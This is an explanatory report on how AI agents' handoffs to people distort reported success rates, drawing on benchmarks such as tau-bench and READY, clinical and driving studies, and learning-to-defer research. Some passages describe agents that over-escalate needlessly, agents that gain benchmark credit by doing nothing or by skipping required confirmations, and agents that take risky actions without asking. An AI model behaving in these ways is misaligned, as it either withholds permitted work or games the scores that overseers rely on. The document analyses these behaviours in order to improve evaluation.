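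In an article about the renewal pilot, Fortune (2026) reported an even higher figure: Doctronic's claim that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. But according to Medical Economics (2026), the company got this figure by comparing treatment plans in 500 urgent care cases. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from checking whether an old prescription is still safe, so the 99.2% is not evidence about renewals.

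None of the published agreement rates come from the AI acting alone. When the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, partly because a physician was still reviewing every decision. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check a 10% sample in the second phase. Suppose the AI then makes 1,000 renewals and 5 are unsafe. Each unsafe renewal has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, so the reviewers have a 59% chance of seeing none of them.

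The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that physicians agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents about three months into the pilot, and Doctronic rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risks at worst.

Agreement is still weaker evidence than MASAI's count of cancers. The reviewing physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician might also approve the renewal without knowing about it, and the case would count as agreement. Finding such errors would require following patients for some months after a renewal and recording what happened to them.

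Future agreement rates may also rise even if the AI gets no better. According to the slides, the AI is no longer allowed to renew prescriptions for one drug. If it had been making mistakes with that drug, its record will now improve because those patients are no longer counted.

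## How do handoffs change the success rates reported for AI agents?

A task agent's success rate can change by tens of percentage points depending on how a test scores the cases the agent passes to a person. The test can count a handoff as a failure, count it as a success if the case needed a person, or leave the case out.

### Three rules, three winners

Suppose 100 customers contact an airline. An AI agent could properly handle 70 of the requests, and the other 30 need a person, perhaps because company policy doesn't let the agent act on them. Three agents deal with the same 100 customers:

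| | Careful agent | Agent that never escalates | Timid agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right actions | 60 | 64 | 39 |
| Wrong actions | 8 | 36 | 1 |
| Needed escalations | 27 | 0 | 30 |
| Needless escalations | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| **Score if every escalation is a failure** | 60% | 64% | 39% |
| **Score if needed escalations are successes** | 87% | 64% | 69% |
| **Score if the test leaves escalations out** | 88% | 64% | 98% |

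If a test counts every escalation as a failure, the agent that never escalates scores highest, even though it takes 36 wrong actions and the careful agent takes 8. If the test leaves escalations out, it measures accuracy only on the cases each agent handles itself, and the timid agent scores highest by handling only 40 of the 100.

The middle rule is the most sensible of the three, but it requires somebody to judge whether each case needed a person. It also penalizes a needless escalation as much as a wrong refund. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) instead weighs the cost of a wrong action against the cost of a person's time, much as Chow's rule does. If a wrong action costs w times as much as an escalation, the total cost is 8w + 32 for the careful agent, 36w for the reckless one and w + 60 for the timid one. The reckless agent, which never escalates, has the lowest total cost only if w is below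 about 1.1. The careful agent has the lowest between about 1.1 and 4, and the timid agent above 4. An airline might reasonably prefer the careful agent for seat changes and the timid one for refunds of several thousand dollars.

Another option is to report the quality of handoffs separately. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) does this for an agent that questions customers and routes their cases. The agent's handoff precision (the share of handoffs that were needed) and handoff recall (the share of needed handoffs that the agent made) were both above 90%. In the example, the careful agent has a precision of 84% and a recall of 90%. The timid agent has a recall of 100% but a precision of only 50%, and the agent that never escalates has a recall of zero.

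### What tau-bench rewards

The best-known tests of customer-service agents are in *τ-bench* (also written tau-bench; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight. The agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing the company's database. Another tool transfers the customer to a person. Under the policy, the agent must transfer the customer if and only if it cannot handle the request itself.

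A conversation passes if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires. The transfer tool doesn't change the database, so tau-bench has no single rule for escalations:

- If the task calls for a change to the database, transferring the customer without making the change fails.
- If the correct outcome is no change, and the customer needs no particular information, a transfer passes whether or not the policy called for one.

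The airline policy says, for instance, that not even a human agent can change the number of passengers on a booking. An AI agent that transfers a customer who asks for this wastes two people's time but leaves the database correct. The policy does require a transfer when a customer wants to cancel a partly flown trip, but an AI agent that simply refuses also leaves the database correct.

An agent can therefore pass many tasks without doing anything. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that immediately ends every conversation scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. An agent that immediately transferred every customer to a human should score about the same. In the original 2024 tests, GPT-4o had the highest score on the airline tasks, at 35.2%. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), at least seven of 14 models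 scored below 38% on the airline tasks, including GPT-5 at 30%.

A do-nothing agent looks even better on tau-bench's measure of consistency, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds on a task in all of k attempts. GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt but under 25% in all eight attempts. The do-nothing agent always does the same thing, so it scores 38% on the airline tasks for any k.

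The best agents now score well above this floor, so it no longer affects which agent ranks first. It could still inflate the score of a weaker agent that transfers to humans too readily.

Tau-bench also encourages the opposite mistake, which is acting when the agent should hand off. If a task requires a change, a needless transfer scores zero, the same as canceling the wrong flight. Suppose an agent estimates a 50% chance that a certain refund is correct and a 40% chance that the policy forbids any change. It maximizes its expected score by issuing the refund, though a real airline would probably want it to ask someone.

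Counting transfers as failures helps the test detect agents that give up too early. *Think Before You Act* (2026) reports that this is the main failure in the telecom tasks of tau2-bench, a later version of the test, where the agent helps a customer fix a phone.

### How later tests changed the rule

Several groups have adapted tau-bench, and their changes affect how much an agent gains or loses by escalating.

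*UniACE* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether each conversation reached the expected outcome, and instructs it to treat a transfer to a person as a rejection of the customer. A transfer would therefore pass when the agent should have refused and fail when it should have helped. The database check scores transfers in much the same way, but equating them with rejections ignores that the customer may still get help after a transfer.

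*MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026) instead checks whether the agent made every tool call on a prescribed list. An agent that does nothing would fail any task with at least one call on its list. Purwar and Choudhary dropped the comparison of final databases, arguing that it was redundant because only tool calls can change the database. But a check for missing calls would not catch an agent that made every prescribed call and then issued a refund nobody asked for. The check also failed one agent for skipping a lookup that was no longer needed because the customer had changed their mind early.

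In some scenarios of *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, the simulated caller must refuse any offer of a transfer. The agent then has to try something else, or the caller hangs up. This comes close to measuring forced error, because the agent can't hand off the hard cases. But it doesn't show whether the agent would have escalated the right calls if the caller had allowed transfers.

Leaving cases out of the score can distort it the most. Tau-bench's software treated empty replies and malformed tool calls as technical faults, retried them up to three times and dropped the conversation from the score if the fault persisted. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) reran the test and counted those conversations as failures. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended 75 of its 150 airline conversations with an empty reply. Its airline score fell from 93.3%, the highest of the 11 models compared,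 to 28.7%, the lowest. The strongest models' scores barely changed.

Leaving out escalations would affect the score in the same way as leaving out empty replies, although an empty reply is a breakdown rather than a handoff. Leaving out unanswered questions can also change how an AI compares with people. Fischer and colleagues cite results for PaperQA2, an agent that answers questions about biology papers. Of the questions they answered, PaperQA2 got 85% right and human experts got 74% right. Of all the questions, PaperQA2 got 66% right and the experts got 68% right.

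### READY: equal accuracy, unequal review

A test can avoid choosing a score for escalations by measuring the accuracy of the agent and its human reviewers together. Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the company Scale AI, do this in READY, their test of AI agents on clinical audits. The procedure has three steps:

1. Each of 16 agents completes all 750 audits alone. It gives a verdict of yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", along with its confidence as a percentage.
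2. On 375 of the cases, the researchers look for the confidence threshold that sends the fewest audits to a reviewer while keeping the combined accuracy at 81% or more. That is the 76% target plus a five-point safety margin.
3. They freeze the threshold and apply it to the other 375 cases. The agent qualifies if a cautious estimate of the combined accuracy, the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, is at least 76%.

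Testing on fresh cases matters because a threshold chosen to suit one set of cases usually does a little worse on another. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds met their targets with the safety margin, compared with 46% without it.

An "indeterminate" verdict is an answer, not a handoff. It can be correct when a patient's record lacks the necessary data, and the agent can be confident in that verdict.

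GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on the first 375 cases, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review:

| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy alone, first 375 cases | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy on the half it was most confident about | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Share sent to reviewers, second 375 cases | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy on kept cases (calculated) | 78% | 84% |
| Combined accuracy if reviewers are 90% right | 82.8% | 85.6% |

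The difference comes from how well each agent's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong verdict, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, where random confidence scores would give 50%. If the agents had sent cases to reviewers at random, each would have needed to send just under half of them to reach 81%. Sonnet 5's confidence scores therefore saved reviewers much more time than GPT-5.4's did.

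The two agents differed more in accuracy on the second set. The published results by verdict imply that GPT-5.4 alone was right on about 69% of those cases and Sonnet 5 on about 75%. This difference explains part of Sonnet 5's higher combined accuracy, but not the gap in review rates, because the researchers had already fixed the thresholds.

The same figures imply that each agent would have been right on about 55% of the cases it sent to reviewers, so more than half of the reviewers' work would have gone into verdicts that were already correct.

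The gap also depends on the target. At a target of 71%, the two agents sent almost the same share to reviewers (12.5% and 12.0%), though GPT-5.4 narrowly failed to qualify. At 80%, they sent 59.2% and 41.6%.

Some of the differences between other agents come from how finely they state their confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values, and the only threshold that met the 76% target sent every case to a reviewer. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the most informative confidence of all 16 agents but still had to send 61.9% of cases to a reviewer, because the next threshold down fell short of the target and the one it used overshot it.

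#### What if the reviewers are less accurate?

No clinician reviewed any cases for this experiment. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right on 90% of whatever cases they received, so the combined accuracy could not exceed 90%.

If reviewers are right only 80% of the time, and the researchers choose new thresholds to allow for this, GPT-5.4 has to send them 68.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 has to send 41.6%. Nine of the 16 agents have to send every case, so they save the reviewers no decisions. If the original thresholds stay in place, GPT-5.4 qualifies only if reviewers are right at least 80.5% of the time. Sonnet 5 needs them to be right only 67.7% of the time, because it hands off fewer cases and so depends less on reviewers.

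The 90% figure may well be optimistic, because reviewers receive cases that are harder than average, at least for the AI. It is also the same for every agent, even though different agents hand off different cases.

The amount of human review needed also depends on how success is defined. In about 22% of the audits, the agent's investigation had a serious flaw, even though its verdict was sometimes correct. When the researchers counted those audits as failures, the share of audits that needed human review to meet the 76% target rose to 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5, and the gap between the two models narrowed by almost half.

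### Resolution, containment and deflection

Companies that use AI in customer service often publish one of three rates, none of which has a standard definition. Containment usually means the share of conversations that end without a human agent joining. Resolution is meant to be the share of conversations in which the customer's problem was solved. Deflection is the share of potential requests to staff that the AI or a help page prevented.

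The reported success rate can depend more on how a company counts customers who give up than on anything the AI does. Suppose 1,000 customers open a chat. The AI solves 500 of their problems, 200 customers give up, and 300 reach a person.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Containment | 700 chats without a person ÷ 1,000 | 70% |
| Resolution, counting silence as success | 700 ÷ 1,000 | 70% |
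| Resolution, counting only solved problems | 500 ÷ 1,000 | 50% |
| Resolution, leaving out transfers | 500 ÷ 700 | 71% |
| Resolution, counting only customers who confirm it (say 250) | 250 ÷ 1,000 | 25% |

A customer who gives up counts as a success in the first two rows. The company can't easily avoid this, because satisfied and frustrated customers may both close the window without saying anything. Counting only the customers who confirm that their problem was solved would undercount successes, since most people don't tell a chatbot that it helped.

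Deflection rates are even harder to interpret because the denominator includes people who never made a request. If 5,000 people visited the help page and only 300 reached a person, a company could report a deflection rate of 94%, but many of those visitors may never have intended to contact anyone.

A company can also raise its containment rate by making its staff hard to reach. If it hides the button for a human agent and half of the 300 customers who would have used it give up instead, containment rises from 70% to 85%. The AI has solved no more problems than before, and 150 more customers have gone without help.

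A better measure would be how many customers come back with the same problem by chat, phone or email within a week or so. The Swedish breast screening trial similarly counted the cancers that appeared after a clear result. This count would still miss customers who switched to another company.

### Handoffs inside a successful task

Many handoffs pass only part of a task to a person. For example, a coding agent might ask which of two designs the user prefers, wait for a password, or edit the wrong file until the user stops it. If the code works in the end, the log may record a success.

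Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on this for Claude Code, its coding agent. When Claude stopped of its own accord, the most common reasons were:

- to offer a choice between approaches (35%)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague request (13%)
- to ask for missing passwords or access (12%)
- to get approval before acting (11%)

When an agent stops to ask for a password, the handoff is weak evidence about its ability, because no agent can guess one. But when it asks the user to choose an approach, the user may be supplying judgment that the agent lacks, since choosing an approach is often the hardest part of a programming task.

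Users' interruptions are more likely to signal an error, but they also happen for other reasons. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when users had enough help to continue alone. Claude itself sorted the stops and interruptions into these categories, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

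New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the work Claude does between the user's messages. If the chance of an interruption is the same in every turn, a 20-turn session has a 64% chance of at least one interruption with a new user and an 85% chance with an experienced user.

The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% doesn't show that Claude makes more mistakes for experienced users. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users turned approval off completely in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. A user who checks every action can reject a bad one before it happens, so they have less need to interrupt. Counting only interruptions therefore misses much of the correcting that new users do.

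Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Together, these trends are better evidence of progress than either would be alone, because more human help could otherwise explain the higher success rate. Easier sessions could still explain some of the fall in interventions. Because engineers still intervened more than three times in an average session, the success rate measures what Claude and the engineer achieved together.

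Suppose a coding agent attempts 100 tasks and 80 succeed. The user did nothing after the first request in 50 of those, answered a question in 20, and corrected a mistake in 10. The logged success rate is 80%. Without any help, the agent would have finished between 50 and 80 of the tasks, and probably no more than about 70, because it was already going wrong in the 10 that the user corrected.

Scoring every question as a failure, though, would reward agents for guessing what the user meant and for deleting files without checking first. Good tests need to distinguish useful questions from needless ones, and Purwar and Choudhary try to do so. In their tests, agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 almost always asked when they needed to, but they also asked many questions whose answers they already had. They did much worse at recognizing when an action was risky enough to need the customer's confirmation.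 These ratings came from AI judges, so they are only rough.

Tau-bench's policies require the agent to list the details of any change and get a "yes" before making it, but this step doesn't count toward the score, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can skip it and still pass. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks from tau2-bench, has an AI judge record whether the agent followed the policy but gives that judgment no weight in the score. An agent that cancels a customer's flight without asking for confirmation gets full marks as long as the customer did want to cancel.

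## How well do people handle the cases handed to them?

People usually have a higher error rate on the cases an AI hands them than they ordinarily do, because those cases tend to be harder and often arrive with little background or time. These errors contribute to the combined error rate through the term (1 − c) × P_off.

In the worked example with 1,000 cases, using people's ordinary error rate of 3.8% instead of their 11.5% rate on the handed-off cases would give a combined error rate of 3.8%, when the true rate was 5.3%. If the handoff raised people's error rate on those cases from 11.5% to 23%, they would do no better than the AI, and the handoffs would prevent no errors.

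### Does it matter that people know the AI deferred?

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested how well people judge the cases an AI defers to them. The task was to say whether a picture from a motion-triggered camera in the Serengeti contained an animal. On a general set of these pictures, individual volunteers had been right 96.1% of the time and the AI 97.2%. The AI deferred about 1% of pictures, and 198 people recruited online judged 80 of those.

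People were right on 58.4% of the deferred pictures when they saw no message about the AI, and on 61.9% when a message said that the AI had deferred, perhaps because they looked harder. Adding the AI's guess to that message took away most of the gain. When people saw a wrong guess without being told that the AI had deferred, their accuracy fell to 41.9%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

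The drop from 96.1% to about 60% somewhat overstates the effect of difficulty. Different people produced the two figures, and the researchers chose the 80 pictures so that the AI was right on exactly half, compared with 57.7% of all the pictures it deferred. Still, people who were right 96.1% of the time would remove about nine tenths of the AI's errors on deferred pictures, while people who were right 61.9% of the time would remove about a tenth.

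People also tended to struggle with the same pictures as the AI. Without seeing its guess, they correctly classified 66.3% of the pictures it got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong.

Clinicians responded less well to deferral in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025). The 259 participants read written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and decided how to treat them. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none. Everyone treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the AI withheld its wrong predictions and a few right ones, and showed a message that it deferred to the clinician on those conditions.

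The results below cover only the conditions on which the AI would defer:

| | No AI | AI's predictions shown | AI defers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferring was better than showing bad predictions, but clinicians still did worse than they had without AI. The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a pneumonia prediction as a hint that the patient didn't have pneumonia, especially with a heart failure prediction displayed alongside, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that deferral did not mean this. Fatigue could also have contributed, because the cases without AI always came first.

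Simulations that reuse clinicians' earlier decisions, as the German breast-screening study did, will miss some of the harm if Jabbour's result carries over. It may not carry over fully, because the screening AI defers a whole exam instead of one condition out of three, which makes its deferrals closer to those in the camera-trap experiment.

### Taking over a moving car

Of the people who receive handoffs, drivers get the least time to respond. Takeover time usually means the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeover time. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, too, some drivers usually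 need far longer than the average, so a warning timed for the average driver gives them too little time.

In one experiment in the review, drivers with five seconds before an obstacle reacted faster than drivers with seven, after an average of 2.1 seconds rather than 2.9. But hurried drivers tend to overreact and control the car less well. Researchers' recommended warning times range from 5 to 15 seconds, but drivers may take much longer warnings for false alarms.

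*Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator study in which 50 of 113 drivers crashed when they had eight seconds to take over from an automated car. The car drove itself at 110 km/h (68 mph) while the driver read a text on a side screen for about six minutes. The vehicle in front then changed lanes and revealed a stationary one, and the car asked the driver to take over. Two faster cars were coming up in the only other lane. Most of the drivers who avoided a crash did so by stopping or slowing sharply before they changed lanes.

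The 44% crash rate can't be generalized to all takeovers, because the researchers adapted a scenario in which 59% of drivers had crashed in an earlier study. They chose it so they could compare drivers who crashed with drivers who didn't. Nobody drove the same scene manually, so we don't know how much the handoff contributed to the crashes. The researchers excluded five people because of technical problems or improper takeovers, such as losing control or never responding. Counting all five as failures would raise the rate to 47%.

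Drivers who are supposed to be watching the road can also take over too late. In the simulator study *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a driver-assistance system reached its limit in a bend, and all 32 drivers crossed into the oncoming lane. They needed extra time to get their hands on the wheel.

For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers from driver-assistance systems on real roads. In 2,031 of them, the car was gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the safety margin, measured as the time left before a collision at the current speeds, reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average margin was smallest about 1.2 seconds after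 the switch.

In most of these takeovers, the gap was smallest after the software was already off, which is a good reason to count crashes for some seconds after a handoff, as Tesla and the federal government do. The drivers didn't necessarily do badly, because the gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect.

### When the thing to find is rare

Handoffs change which cases people see and how hard those cases are. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people searched for a target. They missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

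Radiologists also tend to miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers slipped test cases into the normal breast-screening work of a 14-radiologist practice, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported noticing. Six of the radiologists also read cases in a laboratory session, where cancer was much more common and the miss rate was lower.

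This effect can help people who receive handoffs. North American screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. If an AI cleared 60% of exams and missed almost no cancers, the remaining exams would contain about 8 to 10 cancers per 1,000. Radiologists might then miss a smaller share of cancers than usual, although cancer would still be rare. The same effect hurts someone monitoring an AI that seldom fails, because the AI's mistakes are rare.

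### Loss of practice and attention

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about control rooms in industrial plants, where designers automated what they could and left operators with the rest. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than average. But skills fade without use, and an operator who has spent months monitoring a process may have become a beginner again.

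People who are handed a case may also lack context. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for this. Waymo's remote agents, who take requests from any car in the fleet, are in much the same position, and one of them gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

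Bainbridge also cites research showing that even motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. This applies to a test driver supervising a car, but less to a radiologist who receives a deferred scan, because the deferral draws attention to the scan.

*Ironies of Automation* is an argument with selected examples, so its claims need separate testing. The experiments on rare targets support its claim about attention, and the driving studies support its claim about context. The driving studies provide little evidence about fading skills, because Schnebelen's drivers had gone only a few minutes without controlling the car. In that study, people who drove more each year were more likely to avoid a crash, which fits the idea that practice matters. But the researchers chose the statistical model behind this finding from more than 32,000 candidates,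 so the finding needs confirmation.

How much practice people lose also depends on how much of the work they still do. A radiologist who still reads 40% of a screening program's exams gets plenty of practice, though mostly on harder cases, while a driver whose car hands over control twice a year gets almost none. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, and suggested regular hands-on shifts or simulator sessions.

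Practice with handoffs seems to help. Schnebelen and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which drivers with earlier experience or training took over faster and better. In the respiratory study, deferral raised missed treatments by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and by 2 points among those who had. The experienced group also contained more physicians, so experience may not fully explain the difference.

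### Learning to defer

Since people are sometimes worse than an unsure AI, it makes sense to hand off only the cases they would handle better, as CoDoC does. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a model to take the person's likely errors into account, and called this learning to defer. Write p_AI for the chance that the AI's best answer to a particular case is right, and p_person for the chance that the person would be right. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* proves that combined error is lowest under this rule:

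- hand off when p_person ≥ p_AI

Asking a person also takes time. If losing that time is k times as bad as an error, the AI should hand off only when p_person exceeds p_AI by more than k. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) allows for a fixed penalty of this kind on top of the person's errors.

Madras and colleagues give the example of a melanoma without pigment, which is hard for a model to recognize and may be even harder for a doctor. The table adds made-up probabilities and a second case, and compares the rule with a threshold that hands off a case whenever the AI is less than 80% confident.

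| Case | AI right | Doctor right | 80% threshold | Learning to defer (k = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Melanoma without pigment | 60% | 50% | Hand off | Keep |
| Condition the doctor knows well | 90% | 98% | Keep | Hand off |

With 100 patients of each kind, the threshold rule results in 50 + 10 = 60 errors, while learning to defer results in 40 + 2 = 42. The AI's skill and the doctor's skill are the same under both rules, so the whole difference comes from which patients each of them gets.

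The two approaches coincide if the person has the same probability q of erring on every case. The AI should then hand off when its own chance of error exceeds q + k, which is Chow's rule with d = q + k. A confidence threshold therefore works well when the person's chance of error doesn't vary much from case to case.

Training the model and the handoff rule together can improve results further, because the model can specialize. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* describes a simple model that cannot fit two groups of cases at once, paired with an expert who is perfect on the larger group. The model does best to learn the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. Its forced error could be very high, but that would be a poor measure of how useful it is in this partnership.

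### Where the data on people come from

Systems that learn to defer, such as CoDoC, need records of past cases that include both the right answer and a person's decision. These records are hard to get, and Madras and colleagues simulated the human decision-makers in their experiments. A confidence threshold can be set without the person's decision.

The rule can still work if those records have a different mix of cases. It compares the AI and the person on each kind of case, so making one kind more common doesn't change who is better at it. But if a kind is rare in the records, developers have few human decisions to learn from and may estimate p_person poorly for that kind.

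The bigger trouble is that people themselves change with the mix. Suppose an AI misses 15% of a certain kind of tumor, and developers test doctors on a set of scans in which half contain one. If doctors behaved like the people in the laboratory search experiment, they would miss 7%, and the rule would favor handing these tumors to them. In a clinic where only 1% of scans contain one, the doctors would miss 30%, and the AI should have kept them. (This ignores false alarms, which a real comparison would have to include.)

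Developers need decisions that people made on handed-off cases in the actual workflow, with the actual deferral message. They also need some human decisions on the cases the AI keeps, because staff change and skills fade. Once the system is running, people no longer decide those cases unless the operator sends them a small random sample.

### Reviewers who are never wrong

Some studies avoid the problem by assuming that people get every handed-off case right. P_off is then zero, and combined error is c × A_kept. This is the lowest combined error possible for that set of handoffs, and any reviewer mistake would raise it.

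In the example with 1,000 cases, the assumption lowers the combined error from 5.3% to 3.0%, which makes the combination look more accurate than people working alone. It is actually more accurate only if reviewers err on fewer than 4% of the handed-off cases, about a third of their actual rate. A study without real reviewers can at least publish this break-even rate, so that a hospital can compare it with its own staff's error rate on such cases.

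## Can the AI's errors on handed-off cases be estimated?

The AI's errors on handed-off cases can be estimated if the AI records a decision on a random sample of them and somebody then works out the right answers. Without such a sample, the cases the AI kept can be used only to estimate a range of possible error rates, or a single rate that depends on assumptions nobody can check.

Statisticians would treat this as a missing-data problem. For a handed-off case, the AI's decision, the right answer, or both may be missing. A diagnostic program can easily store its unused guess, but the patient may never have the test that would show whether the guess was right. When a test driver takes over a car, the software's next decision and its outcome are both missing.

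### Bounds that assume nothing

In the worked example with 1,000 cases, the AI made 30 errors on the 800 cases it kept. Its forced error must therefore be between 3%, if it would have got the other 200 all right, and 23%, if it would have got them all wrong. The true figure is 7.6%.

The range is 20 points wide because the AI handed off 20% of the cases, and collecting more cases at the same handoff rate would not narrow it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate.

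Bounds are most useful when coverage is high. In the 2018 trial of the retinopathy program IDx-DR, the software gave no result for 33 of the 852 people with a complete expert grading, so its forced error must lie between 10.6% and 14.4%. In Utah's prescription pilot, the AI escalated 28% of requests. If it had decided every request, physicians might have disagreed with anywhere from 6% to 34% of its decisions.

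Critics usually complain that such ranges are too wide to be worth reporting. The statistician William Cochran considered worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers in the 1950s but, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), abandoned them because they were often very conservative. Manski replies that a wide range is an honest account of what the data can support, and that researchers can narrow it by adding assumptions one at a time. But stronger assumptions make the conclusion less believable, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

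Two fairly weak assumptions narrow the range in the example a good deal. If the AI would do at least as badly on the cases it hands off as on those it keeps, forced error is at least 3.75%. If every case is a yes-or-no question and the AI would do no worse than a coin toss on the cases it hands off, forced error is at most 13%.

Even the raw counts suggest that the AI would make more errors than people, who erred on 3.8% of all 1,000 cases. To match them, the AI could make only 8 errors on the 200 cases it handed off, or 4%. It erred on 3.75% of the cases it kept, and it seems unlikely to do almost as well on the ones it handed off.

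### Adjusting from the kept cases

A tempting shortcut is to predict the AI's errors on handed-off cases from its errors on similar kept ones. If the records label each case as easy or hard, the calculation in the example is simple:

| Kind of case | Kept | Errors on kept cases | All cases | Estimated errors if the AI decides all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 750 | 15 (2%) | 800 | 16 |
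| Hard | 50 | 15 (30%) | 200 | 60 |
| Total | 800 | 30 | 1,000 | 76 |

This gives the right answer, 7.6%, because in the example the hard cases the AI handed off were no harder for it than the hard cases it kept. Without the labels, estimating the forced error from the kept cases would give 3.75%.

Now suppose the AI handed off most of the hard cases because the images were blurred, which the records do not mention, and that it would have erred on 90 of those 150 cases instead of 45. The adjusted estimate would still be 7.6%, but the true forced error would be 12.1%. The kept cases would look the same as before, so analyzing them more carefully would not reveal the mistake.

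Statisticians call data "missing at random" when the recorded information accounts for any connection between the missing values and the reason they are missing. The name is unfortunate, because the AI in the table meets this condition even though it hands off hard cases far more often than easy ones. Manski thinks the assumption is rarely credible for data from ordinary operations. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring unrecorded reasons why data are missing leads to misleading evaluations. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only bounds when the human decision-maker knew more than the records contain.

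An operator is better placed than an outside researcher to estimate the AI's errors on handed-off cases. The AI can react only to its input, so an operator that stores the full input has everything that led the AI to hand off a case, apart from any randomness in the software. But when a pharmacist, a customer or a test driver starts the handoff, the reason may not be in any log.

### What a random audit buys

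An operator can estimate the AI's error rate on handed-off cases with a random audit. The AI records a provisional decision on every case it hands off, but nobody acts on it. The operator then picks some of those cases at random and checks the AI's decisions against the right answers. Storing the decisions costs almost nothing. Most of the expense is in establishing the right answers, and a sample reduces how many are needed.

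Suppose the operator checks 40 of the 200 handed-off cases and finds that the AI was wrong on 9.

- error rate on audited cases = 9 ÷ 40 = 22.5%
- forced error = 0.8 × 3.75% + 0.2 × 22.5% = 7.5%
- standard error of the audited rate = √(0.225 × 0.775 ÷ 40) = 6.6 points
- 95% range for forced error = 7.5% ± 1.96 × 0.2 × 6.6 points, or about 5% to 10%

Checking 40 handed-off cases narrows the range for the AI's overall error rate from 20 points to about 5. That is enough to establish that this AI is worse than people at the whole job, because their error rate of 3.8% is below the range. The AI's error rate on the handed-off cases alone is much less certain, and could be anywhere from about 10% to 35%. This uncertainty has a smaller effect on the overall rate because only a fifth of the cases are handed off.

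The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many handed-off cases the operator checks, rather than what share of all handoffs they make up. At the same coverage, a company with 200,000 handoffs would also get a range of about 5 points by checking 40 random cases. It would have to check about 160 to halve that range.

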